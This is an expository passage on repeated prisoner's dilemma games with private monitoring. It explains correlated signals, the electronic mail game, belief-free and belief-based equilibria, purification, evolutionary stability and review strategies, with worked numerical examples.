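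Players who randomise can escape the result, because a signal about an uncertain action is informative. Aoyagi and colleagues go further and write that any cooperative equilibrium under private monitoring must involve randomising. Taken literally, this claim contradicts a later result by Matsushima himself. *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring* (2001) proves that sufficiently patient players in a prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals can sustain almost any payoffs that give each at least its guaranteed minimum. The players never randomise or communicate, and their signals can be quite inaccurate.

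The two positions are closer than they seem. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that a cooperative equilibrium with independent signals needs players who are *indifferent*, meaning that two ways of continuing give them equal payoffs. An indifferent player can choose between them by tossing a coin or by following its last signal. If it follows the signal, it doesn't randomise, but it does respond to information that reveals nothing about the other player. Matsushima's later result therefore gives up the assumption that players ignore irrelevant information.

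A player who strictly prefers one action to another has no reason to let an irrelevant signal change its choice. But an indifferent player loses nothing by punishing after a bad signal and cooperating after a good one, and doing so gives the other player a reason to cooperate. Strategies that forgive at random work this way.

However, a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting only if the immediate gain from defecting exactly equals the later loss, which depends on the discount factor δ. A strategy that leaves a player indifferent at δ = 0.9 no longer does so at δ = 0.91. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore ask which equilibria remain if a strategy must be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. They call these *Blackwell equilibria*.

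With perfect monitoring, the two players in the running example can meet this requirement and still cooperate, because grim trigger is an equilibrium for every δ above 0.26. They need not know δ exactly. With conditionally independent private signals, however, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. This may apply to players who are unsure how long their relationship will last or how much the other cares about the future. The result does not rule out cooperation between players who know δ precisely.

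Communication can also keep incentives strict. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) gives conditions under which patient players who can talk to each other sustain cooperation without having to be indifferent between actions.

### How much correlation it takes

The remaining assumption is that the players' errors are independent. If the errors tend to occur together, a bad signal is still no evidence of a defection, but it suggests that the other player has a bad signal too. That can be reason enough to punish, because a player who expects the other to choose B should also choose B.

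In the two-period game, suppose again that each player chooses G after a good signal and B after a bad one. Player 1 gets a bad signal and thinks that player 2 has one with probability r. Choosing G pays 3(1 − r) on average, and choosing B pays r. B is better if

r > 3(1 − r), which means r > 3/4.

The table shows what happens when both players cooperate and each gets a bad signal 10 per cent of the time.

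| How often both signals are bad | Chance that the other's signal is bad if one's own is | Average from choosing G | Average from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10% | 2.70 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 7.5% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 10% (always the same) | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At 9 per cent, the agreement works. Two players who keep to it get 4.76 each on average. If one of them defects in period 1, the other gets a bad signal with probability 0.9 and chooses B. The defector then gets at most 4.2, even if it knows exactly what the other saw. At 5 per cent the signals are strongly correlated, but a player with a bad signal still prefers G, so the agreement fails as completely as it does with independent signals.

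More accurate signals hardly lower the correlation that the players need. Bhaskar and van Damme describe correlation by a number ρ, which is 0 for independent signals and 1 for identical ones. When both players cooperate, the chance that the other's signal is bad, given that one's own is, equals

ε + ρ(1 − ε).

This exceeds 3/4 only if ρ is above 0.72 when ε = 0.1, and above 0.747 when ε = 0.01. The requirement gets slightly stricter as the signals improve, because a player with a bad signal has less reason to expect a second error unless the errors are linked.

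The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the good continuation is worth H to each player and the bad one L, a player punishes only if r is above H/(H + L). With L at 1, raising H from 3 to 9 makes the threat of losing the good continuation a stronger deterrent, but it also raises the threshold from 75 to 90 per cent. A player with more to lose from a breakdown needs to be surer, before punishing, that the other has already given up on cooperation.

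### The electronic mail game

When r is 90 per cent, each player is fairly confident that the other agrees about what happened, but they do not have *common knowledge*. That requires that both know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A bad signal under public monitoring is common knowledge. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that a long but finite chain of such knowledge can be very different from an endless one.

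The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* describes Rubinstein's game with two players named Lizzi and Joanna. Each chooses A or B. With probability 0.51 they are in a situation where both want to choose A, and with probability 0.49 they are in one where both want to choose B. A player who chooses B alone loses more than she would gain by coordinating correctly.

Only Lizzi knows which situation has arisen. In the second situation, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms that it arrived, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

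If Joanna has received nothing, the first situation is much more likely, so she chooses A. Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message was lost, or it arrived and Joanna's reply was lost. The first explanation is slightly more likely, because the second requires one message to get through before another fails. So Lizzi thinks it more likely than not that Joanna has received nothing and will choose A. That makes B too risky for Lizzi, and she chooses A too.

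The same reasoning applies to Joanna if she has received one message and no answer to her reply, then to Lizzi after two messages, and so on. Each time, the player who is waiting for an answer thinks her own message is more likely to have been lost than the answer. Both players therefore choose A even after a hundred messages have arrived, although both know that the second situation has arisen and that the other knows it too.

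Private signals create a similar problem when a player's decision to punish depends on what it thinks the other saw, which depends on what the other thinks it saw. But unlike in the mail game, near-agreement can be enough if the players have an event that is *p-evident*, meaning that whenever the event occurs, every player thinks it has occurred with probability at least p. If p is close to 1, each player is nearly sure of the event, nearly sure that the other is nearly sure, and so on at every level. In the mail game, no number of messages achieves this, because the sender of the last message always thinks it probably didn't arrive.

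### Almost-public monitoring and limited memory

Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, use this idea to describe private signals that are nearly public. Imagine a public signal of which each player reads its own slightly unreliable copy. Their definition has two parts:

- For any actions, the probability that all players read a particular signal is close to the probability of that signal under public monitoring.
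- A player who reads a particular signal is nearly certain that the others have read the same one.

Together these mean that every signal is p-evident with p close to 1. The definition requires the players to agree but does not require their signals to be accurate.

Mailath and Morris then prove that if an equilibrium for public signals is strict and has *bounded recall*, it is still an equilibrium when the players read separate copies that are similar enough. Bounded recall means that a fixed number of recent signals is enough to determine what each player does. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, needs only the last two.

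The proof needs both strictness and bounded recall. In a strict equilibrium, each player prefers its prescribed action by some margin, so a slight doubt about what the other will do does not change its choice. Bounded recall keeps the doubt slight. If the two players' copies of the signal differ in 2 per cent of rounds, the chance that they match in all of the last three rounds is 94 per cent, but the chance falls to 36 per cent for the last fifty. A player whose strategy depends on all fifty cannot be confident that the other is following the same part of the plan.

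Grim trigger is the standard example of unbounded recall, because a bad signal in round 1 still determines a player's action in round 1,000. In the earlier example, two firms watch a market price, which is high with probability 0.8 if only one of them holds back output and 0.1 if neither does. With the payoffs of Wolitzky's first period, grim trigger meets Mailath and Morris's condition for a strict equilibrium under public monitoring if δ is above about 0.91.

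Now suppose each firm reads its own copy of the price, with a 1 per cent chance that the other firm's copy differs. Firm 1 reads a low price and stops holding back. It is then 99 per cent sure that firm 2 has done the same, so the odds that firm 2 is still holding back are 1 to 99. But firm 1 reads a high price in each of the next few rounds. A high price is eight times as likely if firm 2 is still holding back as if neither firm is, so each one multiplies those odds by about eight. After three high prices the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour, and after five firm 1 is almost certain that firm 2 is still holding back.

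Grim trigger requires firm 1 to keep defecting forever, but firm 1 now believes that firm 2 never saw the low price, so it would do better to return to cooperation before firm 2 notices anything. Such a run of prices is rare, but an equilibrium requires a best response after every history that can occur. Grim trigger is therefore no longer an equilibrium, however closely the two copies match. Closer copies only make firm 1 more confident at the start that firm 2 also saw the low price, so firm 1 needs a few more high prices to change its mind.

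Whether grim trigger survives depends on how the price responds to the firms' actions. If a high price were more likely when both firms defect than when only one does, each high price would strengthen firm 1's belief that firm 2 had stopped cooperating, and grim trigger would survive. Mailath and Morris show that even then grim trigger can fail if a firm sees more detail than high or low. Some kinds of high price may be more likely when the other firm is still cooperating, and a long enough run of those would lead the firm to believe that it is.

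This result extends to all strict equilibria in which early signals can affect behaviour indefinitely, if players can carry out the strategy with a finite number of internal states. When the private signals are detailed enough, none of these equilibria survives even the slightest move from public to private monitoring.

It can be hard to tell whether a rule has bounded recall. The rule of defecting for two rounds after a bad signal does not, although it seems to need a memory of only two or three rounds. Players ignore signals during a punishment, so during a long run of bad signals they cooperate every third round, and the timing depends on when the run began. No fixed number of recent signals is enough to work out that timing, and two players who disagree about when the run began can keep cooperating in different rounds until it ends. Mailath and Morris corrected an earlier paper in which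 they had wrongly claimed that the strategies behind one of their results had bounded recall.

Limiting memory can also shrink the set of payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota on prisoner's dilemmas with public signals, where requiring bounded recall and identical behaviour from both players shrinks this set drastically for some parameters. However, *Folk theorems with bounded recall under (almost) perfect monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2011) proves that patient players with perfect monitoring can sustain almost any payoffs above their guaranteed minimum using bounded recall and essentially strict incentives. The same strategies remain an equilibrium under private monitoring, as long as the signals are almost perfect and highly correlated.

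## Forgiving at random, so that no agreement on the past is needed

Unlike a player who strictly prefers to cooperate, one who is indifferent between cooperating and defecting loses nothing by punishing a bad signal. Each player can make the other indifferent by using generous tit-for-tat with the right probabilities, and then neither has to work out what the other has seen.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium *belief-free* if, after every private history, each player's strategy from then on is optimal whatever the other player has seen. In other words, a player who secretly learned the other's private history would still have no reason to change its strategy (Heller 2017, *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*).

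The idea comes from two 2002 journal papers on the prisoner's dilemma, one by Piccione and one by Ely and Välimäki. In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier version of their paper, Ely and Välimäki (1999) prove that patient players can reach almost any payoffs above their guaranteed minimum if their private signals are accurate enough. The signals may be independent, and the players need only a few internal states and a way to randomise.

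### How strongly to retaliate

A player's *retaliation intensity*, w, is the probability that it cooperates after a good signal minus the probability that it cooperates after a bad one. The intensity is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores its signals.

Suppose that player 2 uses generous tit-for-tat with intensity w, and player 1 is choosing between cooperating and defecting. As in the running example, g = ℓ. The effects of defecting are as follows:

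1. Player 1 gains g in the current round, whether or not player 2 cooperates.
2. Player 2 gets a bad signal with probability 1 − ε instead of ε, so a bad signal becomes more likely by 1 − 2ε.
3. A bad signal makes player 2 less likely to cooperate in the next round by w. Defecting therefore lowers the probability that player 2 cooperates by (1 − 2ε)w.
4. Player 2's cooperation is worth 1 + g to player 1, whatever player 1 itself does in that round. Since the next round counts δ times as much as this one, player 1 expects to lose δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)w.

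Player 1 is indifferent if the gain equals the loss:

g = δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)w,

which gives

w = g / (δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)).

The loss stops after one round because player 2 responds only to its latest signal. Player 2's move two rounds from now depends on what player 1 does next, which player 1 can still choose.

In the running example, w is about 0.365. Defecting immediately raises player 1's payoff by 0.357 and makes player 2 29 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the next round. That drop in cooperation lowers player 1's payoff by 0.397, or 0.357 after discounting.

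Aoyagi and colleagues derive the same formula, and Kayaba and colleagues prove that generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if and only if its intensity has this value and the value is at most 1. Both assume that g = ℓ. If g and ℓ differ, the temptation to defect depends on what the other player is about to do. In *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2007), Olszewski notes that the strategy then needs several probabilities, which must satisfy a system of linear equations.

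The intensity has to be exact because any other value gives player 1 a strict preference. Against tit-for-tat in the running example, player 1 would gain 0.36 from defecting but lose 0.98, so player 1 would always cooperate and ignore bad signals. Punishment broke down earlier for the same reason. If player 2's intensity were below 0.365, player 1 would always defect.

### Why beliefs stop mattering

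The formula fixes the difference between two probabilities but not their level. The most cooperative version, which we call the *generous rule*, starts by cooperating, always cooperates after a good signal and cooperates after a bad one with probability 1 − w. In the running example, a player using it forgives about 63 per cent of bad signals.

Suppose player 2 uses this rule. The table shows player 1's average discounted payoff from the current round onwards, depending on player 2's last signal, which player 1 cannot see.

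| Player 2's last signal | Player 1 cooperates now | Player 1 defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Bad | 0.906 | 0.906 |

Player 1 would rather player 2 had seen a good signal, because player 2 is then certain to cooperate. But player 1 cannot change what player 2 saw, and whichever signal it was, player 1's two actions give it the same payoff. Player 1 can therefore choose without estimating which signal player 2 saw.

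In the earlier example, both players cooperate and only player 1 gets a bad signal. Player 1 may be certain that the signal is false, but it can still defect with probability 0.365, as the rule requires, because defecting does not lower its expected payoff. Player 2 may then take the defection for an unprovoked attack. The players still disagree about who started it, but neither needs the other's agreement to carry on.

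### Cooperation in the running example

The disagreement fades because each player forgives most bad signals. A false bad signal makes the player who receives it defect with probability 0.365. Each extra defection leads to an average of 0.29 further defections in the next round, compared with 0.8 under tit-for-tat. One false signal therefore causes about half a defection in total, on average.

Let x be the long-run probability that a player cooperates when both use the generous rule. A player defects with probability w after a bad signal, and it gets a bad signal with probability εx + (1 − ε)(1 − x). Therefore

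x = 1 − w[εx + (1 − ε)(1 − x)].

With ε = 0.1 and w = 0.365, x is about 0.95. Two tit-for-tat players with the same signals cooperate half the time.

The players' average payoff is easiest to calculate for a player who always cooperates, since every way of playing against the rule pays the same. Such a player gets 1 in the first round. In each later round, the other player retaliates against a false bad signal with probability wε, which costs 1 + g. The average discounted payoff is therefore

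1 − δ(1 + g)wε = 1 − gε/(1 − 2ε),

or about 0.955. A player who always defects against the rule gets the same amount. It gains 0.357 in every round, but the other player cooperates in only 67 per cent of rounds after the first.

The loss shrinks to zero as the signals become more accurate. The sudden drop from the earlier two-period game does not occur here, because the generous rule does not give players strict incentives.

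The random rule's average payoff of 0.955 is much higher than the 0.369 that grim trigger yields under public monitoring with equally accurate signals. Because the strategies differ, this comparison does not show that private signals are better than public ones. As Aoyagi and colleagues note, the random rule is also an equilibrium under public monitoring. A player using it ignores the signal about itself, so the payoff is again 0.955.

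Players who share their signals can also soften grim trigger by using a public random draw to decide whether bad signals start permanent defection. If a round with at least one bad signal starts it only 6 per cent of the time, each player is just willing to cooperate and their average payoff is about 0.906. If only a round with two bad signals can start it, the probability has to be about 52 per cent, and the payoff rises to 0.955. Most of the random rule's apparent advantage therefore comes from its leniency.

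### Noisier signals need harsher retaliation

The less accurate the signals, the less a defection changes what the other player sees, so each bad signal must bring more retaliation to deter defection. False bad signals also become more common, so players who did nothing wrong suffer harsher punishments more often.

The table shows the effect on two players who use the generous rule in the running example, with δ = 0.9.

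| Signal error (ε) | Required intensity (w) | Bad signals forgiven | Long-run cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 70% | 99.6% | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 63% | 95% | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 51% | 86% | 0.881 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 27% | 69% | 0.732 |
| 0.35 | 0.97 | 3% | 52% | 0.583 |
| 0.4 | 1.46 | no such equilibrium | – | – |

A player's response to a signal cannot have an intensity above 1, because it cannot do more than always cooperate after a good signal and always defect after a bad one. The equilibrium therefore exists only if

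δ ≥ g / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + g)).

With δ = 0.9, the equilibrium can exist with signals that are wrong up to about 35 per cent of the time. At that limit w is 1, so the rule becomes tit-for-tat and the players cooperate only half the time. With ε = 0.1, the equilibrium exists for any δ above about 0.33, slightly more than the 0.26 required for grim trigger under perfect monitoring.

Greater patience lowers the required intensity but does not raise the players' payoff. The discount factor cancels out of the payoff formula because more patient players retaliate less often but care more about future retaliation. In the running example, the average payoff is still 0.955 at δ = 0.999. Only better signals or a lower temptation to defect would raise it.

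In their experiment, Kayaba and colleagues set the temptation to defect low, at g = 2/9, so that the equilibrium would exist even with poor signals. The game continued after each round with probability 29/30. The equilibrium required a retaliation intensity of 0.235 when signals were right 90 per cent of the time and 0.47 when they were right 70 per cent of the time. However, the subjects did not retaliate more strongly when signals were worse.

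### The same intensity can support very different outcomes

A much less cooperative rule also has the required intensity. Under this rule, a player starts by defecting, cooperates with probability 0.365 after a good signal and always defects after a bad one. If both players in the running example use it, they cooperate only 5 per cent of the time in the long run and each get an average payoff of about 0.045.

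One player can also use the harsh rule while the other uses the generous one. Ely and colleagues prove that players can combine strategies from different belief-free equilibria in this way, as long as both equilibria have the same optimal actions in each round. In the running example, the generous player then gets 0.045 and the harsh player gets 0.955. Neither player can change its own payoff by switching to the other rule, because that payoff depends only on the other player's rule.

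Mamiya and Ichinose study this kind of control without assuming an equilibrium. They look for strategies that force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Among strategies that look back at most one round, they find that only two types can do this when there are observation errors. The first is unconditional strategies, which ignore what happened. The second is *zero-determinant strategies*, named after the matrix calculation used to find them, which include rules that fix the other player's payoff at a constant. The random rules above fix it this way in the limit where players do not discount the future.

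More complicated belief-free strategies can favour one player even further. Olszewski uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. He constructs an equilibrium in which player 1 averages nearly 2.5 and player 2 only slightly more than its guaranteed minimum of 1. Player 1 can defect in almost half of all rounds, on a fixed schedule, without later punishment.

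The schedule cannot make exactly half the rounds free. Player 1 defects in the free rounds anyway, so it has to use the remaining rounds to punish player 2's defections from all rounds. If every second round were free, these punishments could require player 1 to defect with a probability slightly above 1. Making m out of every 2m + 1 rounds free keeps that probability at or below 1 if the players are patient and their signals accurate.

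### Whether an indifferent player would follow the rule

An indifferent player has no reason to deviate from the required probabilities, but no reason to follow them either. It could ignore every bad signal and do just as well. If the other player expected this, it would defect. The equilibrium therefore depends on both players following the required probabilities without any personal incentive to do so.

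The standard answer to this objection, for mixed strategies in general, is *purification* (Harsanyi 1973). Suppose that each player's payoffs vary slightly from round to round for reasons only that player can see, such as cooperating being a little more convenient on some days than on others. The player then has a strict preference each time, but its choices look random to everyone else. If an equilibrium with these variations approaches the mixed equilibrium as the variations shrink, the mixed equilibrium is a good approximation of what players with strict preferences would do.

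Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, find that this answer fails for Ely and Välimäki's strategies if players still remember only one round after the variations are added. They prove this for perfect monitoring and almost all distributions of the variations.

In the running example, suppose player 2 responds only to its last signal. On average, player 1 then loses as much by defecting after a good signal as after a bad one. Player 1 cooperates when the day's variation makes cooperating better, which is equally likely after either signal, so its retaliation intensity is zero, however small the variations are. Player 2 then has no reason to cooperate, and the same argument applies with the players reversed.

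The result depends on the limit to memory. If players can use their entire history in the game with variations, any equilibrium in which they always give both actions a positive probability can be purified. A player following the generous rule never defects after a good signal, so the rule doesn't meet this condition, but a version in which the player occasionally does so would. The players would then need a much more complicated strategy than the generous rule, which requires remembering only one signal.

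The exact intensity depends on δ, so these are not Blackwell equilibria in the sense of Cavounidis and colleagues. But a small mistake about δ creates only a weak incentive to deviate. If the players set w for δ = 0.9 and the true value is 0.91, defecting once leaves a player just 0.004 worse off.

Players might therefore choose a somewhat higher intensity to be safe. Suppose both players in the running example cooperate after every good signal and after half of all bad ones, so that w = 0.5. Against such a player, constant defection averages 0.807, following the rule averages 0.930 and always cooperating averages 0.939. Constant defection is now clearly worse than following the rule. The rule is no longer an equilibrium, because each player would do slightly better by ignoring bad signals, but the gain is only about 1 per cent. Players who follow the rule out of habit, or who dislike ignoring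 an apparent defection, could easily forgo it.

### Why defectors can spread

Heller tests belief-free equilibria in a large population where pairs meet to play the repeated game. Everyone starts with the same strategy, a few players try another one, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. For the original strategy to be evolutionarily stable, the newcomers must do worse than the majority. Under the weaker requirement of *neutral stability*, they may do as well but not better.

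The generous rule fails both tests. The table shows each row strategy's average payoff against each column strategy in the running example.

| | Against the generous rule | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous rule** | 0.955 | −0.251 |
| **Constant defection** | 0.955 | 0 |

A player facing the generous rule earns as much by defecting as by cooperating. But defectors get 0 against each other, while a player using the rule loses 0.251 against a defector by continuing to forgive. If 1 per cent of the population always defects, defectors average 0.946 and the others 0.943. This small advantage grows as defectors become more common, until nobody cooperates.

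Heller proves that this weakness is general. A belief-free equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable only if it is *trivial*, meaning that the players play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round, regardless of what they have seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means constant defection. Neutral stability also requires a trivial equilibrium if the signals carry some information and the payoffs do not coincide in special ways.

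Neutral stability may be too strict a requirement. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to choose each action a third of the time. It is not neutrally stable, but it can be a good prediction of average behaviour over time. Heller therefore introduces a milder test. An equilibrium fails it only if small groups can take over the population one after another, ending at an evolutionarily stable strategy. Constant defection is such a strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and non-trivial belief-free equilibria fail even this test. A single group of constant defectors can take over from most of the ones that economists have proposed.

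The argument applies to a population that can drift between strategies. Two players who already use the generous rule gain nothing by switching to defection, so their cooperation need not break down. The effect the argument describes is also slow to appear when defectors are rare. But the argument makes it hard to explain why players who learn from one another's success would settle on this rule in the first place.

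Economists have found more stable ways to cooperate when they change what the players know:

- If the players' signals are sufficiently correlated, cooperation can be evolutionarily stable. One route is the almost-public monitoring described earlier. Another is Kandori's *weakly belief-free equilibrium*, in which a player has to estimate only the other's latest signal.
- If the players can report their signals to each other, they can have strict incentives in the game itself and be indifferent only between true and false reports. Heller sketches an argument that these equilibria are neutrally stable.

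Neither helps players who have independent signals and cannot communicate. All the methods Heller reviews for this case fail his milder test, including Bhaskar and Obara's, which does not make beliefs irrelevant. In their method, players randomise at the start between grim trigger and constant defection. They are already willing to use constant defection, so defectors can spread there too.

When Heller wrote, no one knew whether any new method could make cooperation stable in this case. He points out that the answer matters for competition law. If no such method exists, firms whose signals are close to independent would need to communicate to collude, so preventing communication would be an effective way to stop them.

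But Heller also cites a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how the players observe each other. Together with his own result, this suggests that constant defection is the only outcome in the prisoner's dilemma that survives small changes both in monitoring and in how potential opponents behave.

### Games in which the method reaches fewer outcomes

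The prisoner's dilemma suits this method unusually well because cooperating always helps the other player and defecting always hurts them, so each player can reward or punish the other whatever the other is doing. Ely and colleagues find that in most other games, belief-free equilibria do not yield a folk theorem, even when the noise in the signals disappears.

Olszewski gives the example of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one.

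| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses O |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses O** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Player 2 has no action that always rewards player 1, because choosing B rewards player 1 only if player 1 also chooses B. To keep player 1 indifferent between B and O, player 2 has to choose B a third of the time and O two thirds of the time, which gives player 1 an average of 2/3 from either action. This is also player 1's guaranteed minimum, so player 2 cannot keep player 1 indifferent and reward it at the same time.

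Belief-free equilibria in this game can therefore reach only payoffs that the players could also get by combining the equilibria of the one-round game. For example, the players could average 1.5 each by alternating between both choosing B and both choosing O, without using their signals. A folk theorem would allow some payoffs that belief-free equilibria cannot reach, such as about 4/3 for player 1 and slightly more than 2/3 for player 2.

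The method is harder to apply with more than two players, even in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Olszewski reports that his simple construction does not extend easily to larger groups, but Yamamoto has shown that belief-free strategies can bring such groups close to full cooperation in these games.

With two players and inaccurate signals, the remaining obstacle is the loss from false alarms, which patience alone does not reduce under the generous rule. When players respond to each signal separately, a single error can trigger retaliation. In his folk theorem for inaccurate signals, Matsushima addresses this by adding a review phase to Ely and Välimäki's strategies, so that players judge each other on many signals at once.

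## Tracking beliefs and judging over many rounds

Under the generous rule, players punish bad signals even when they know the signals are false. An older approach gives players a reason to believe the signals, because the other player may have been defecting from the start.

*Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) used this approach to show that players with private signals can come close to full cooperation. The result requires small errors, patient players and a condition on the payoffs. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) simplified the method and extended it to every prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each player randomises once, before the first round, between grim trigger and constant defection.

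### What a bad signal now reveals

Suppose player 1 has chosen grim trigger and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that player 2 has too. The signal error is ε = 0.1, and player 1 gets a bad signal in round 1. There are two explanations:

- Player 2 cooperated and the signal is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- Player 2 defected and the signal is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

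They are equally likely, so the probability that player 2 cooperated falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Even if player 2 cooperated, there is a 10 per cent chance that it received a false bad signal about player 1 and will defect in round 2. The probability that player 2 will cooperate in round 2 is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

After a good signal, the probability that player 2 cooperated rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, but the probability that it will cooperate again is only 0.89, because every round brings a new risk that player 2 has misread player 1. Even after a long run of good signals, player 1's confidence that player 2 will cooperate next settles at 0.8875, and a bad signal then lowers it to 0.42.

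These figures also show why the players have to randomise at the start. If player 2 were certain to begin with grim trigger, player 1 would expect it to cooperate in round 2 with probability 0.9, whatever signal player 1 received. That is higher than the probability of 0.8875 that player 1 assigns after a long run of good signals. If player 1 is willing to cooperate at 0.8875, it would also cooperate at 0.9, even after a bad signal in round 1. Bhaskar and Obara show that players can do without the randomisation only if their errors are sufficiently correlated.

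### Why patience gets in the way

Player 1 should stop cooperating if player 2 is too unlikely to still be cooperating. The table shows player 1's average payoff from the current round onwards in the running example, with δ = 0.9.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 is still using grim trigger | Player 2 now always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.402 | −0.039 |
| Constant defection | 0.149 | 0 |

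Grim trigger earns 0.253 more than constant defection if player 2 is still cooperating and 0.039 less if not. Player 1 therefore prefers to keep cooperating as long as it believes the probability that player 2 is still cooperating is above 0.13. A bad signal lowers that probability only to 0.45, so player 1 keeps cooperating.

A patient player risks little by cooperating for one more round with a possible defector, but it could lose many rounds of cooperation by defecting on a cooperator. When g = ℓ, the threshold is

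π = g(1 − δ(1 − ε)²) / (δ(1 − 2ε)),

which falls as δ rises. In the running example, it has to be below 0.8875, so that players go on cooperating after good signals, and above 0.42, so that they stop after a bad one. This requires δ to be between about 0.36 and 0.57.

The probability of starting with grim trigger must also equal π, because players randomise only if they are indifferent. The 0.9 in the example above is slightly too high for an equilibrium. As with the generous rule, the right probability depends on δ.

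Patient players can get round the problem by making the present round matter less for the future. Bhaskar and Obara describe two ways to do this:

- After each round, a public random event tells both players whether to forget the past and start again. If they restart with probability 0.6, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Each player then begins with grim trigger with probability 0.88, and the average payoff is 0.79.
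- Without a public event, the players can divide the rounds into separate games. With nine games, rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on form the next, and a bad signal affects only the game in which it occurs. The effective discount factor is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the average payoff is 0.68.

Both payoffs are well below the 0.955 that the generous rule yields with the same signals, although Bhaskar and Obara prove that the payoff approaches 1 as errors become rare. Their method has the advantage that players are indifferent only in the first round and then strictly prefer to follow the strategy. Small private variations in payoffs can also replace the initial randomisation, so the method passes the purification test that caused trouble for the random rules.

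The calculations stay manageable because the other player is either still using grim trigger or defecting forever, so a single probability describes player 1's belief. With more than two players, Bhaskar and Obara need to track little more than the probability that nobody has stopped cooperating. Most strategies do not allow this shortcut. Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, observes that inferences about the other's private history quickly become complicated, even for fairly simple strategies. Wolitzky calls the constructions delicate and difficult to generalise.

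### Counting bad signals over a block of rounds

Matsushima's review strategies deal with false alarms by pooling signals. Each player chooses an action and keeps to it for a block of rounds. At the end, it counts the bad signals it received and may punish the other player in the next block if there were too many. *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* (Yamamoto, 2012) extends the method to general games with any number of players.

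In a block of 100 rounds with ε = 0.1, a player who always cooperates averages 10 bad signals, with a standard deviation of 3, while a player who always defects averages 90. Almost any limit between these numbers separates the two players. The table compares limits of 20 and 16 bad signals.

| Defections in the block | Average number of bad signals | Chance of exceeding 20 | Chance of exceeding 16 |
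|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.08% | 2% |
| 5 | 14 | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 18 | 20% | 68% |
| 20 | 26 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 90 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Under the limit of 20, a steady cooperator is almost never punished and a steady defector is always caught. But a player who defects five times escapes punishment 98 per cent of the time.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the punishment. Suppose δ is close enough to 1 that every round counts about the same. With g = 0.357, defecting throughout a block gains 35.7. As under the generous rule, the punishment should make a player indifferent between always cooperating and always defecting, so it has to lower the player's payoff by about 36. With a limit of 20, five defections then gain 1.8 and add only 0.7 to the expected punishment, so a selfish player would cheat about five times in every block.

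The lower limit of 16 removes this temptation. A single defection still usually goes unpunished, but it adds 0.53 to the expected punishment and gains only 0.36. Five defections add 6.5. Always cooperating and always defecting are now equally good, and any mixture of the two within a block is worse.

The other player can impose this punishment by defecting throughout the next block with probability 0.27. A steady cooperator exceeds the limit in only 2 per cent of blocks, so two players who start by cooperating average a payoff of about 0.992, compared with 0.955 under the generous rule. With longer blocks and suitable limits, the payoff approaches 1.

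The drawback is that the players have to wait 100 rounds for a punishment. At δ = 0.9, a round in the next block counts only about 0.00003 times as much as the same round in this one. The threat of defection throughout the next block deters defection throughout this one only if δ is at least about 0.987.

### What a player can learn during the block

The block calculation also relies on independent signals. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains why with a year-long review. Each day, a player gets a good signal with probability 0.6 if the other player cooperates and 0.3 if the other player defects. One day's signal is weak evidence, but over 365 days a player who always cooperates produces about 219 good signals, while one who always defects produces about 110.

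If one player counts 250 good signals before the year is over, the other is certain to pass the review, whatever it does in the remaining days. The second player cannot know this if the signals are independent, but if they are correlated, its own signals may suggest that it has passed, and it can defect for the rest of the year. Sugaya solves this problem by letting the players communicate about when to change their behaviour.

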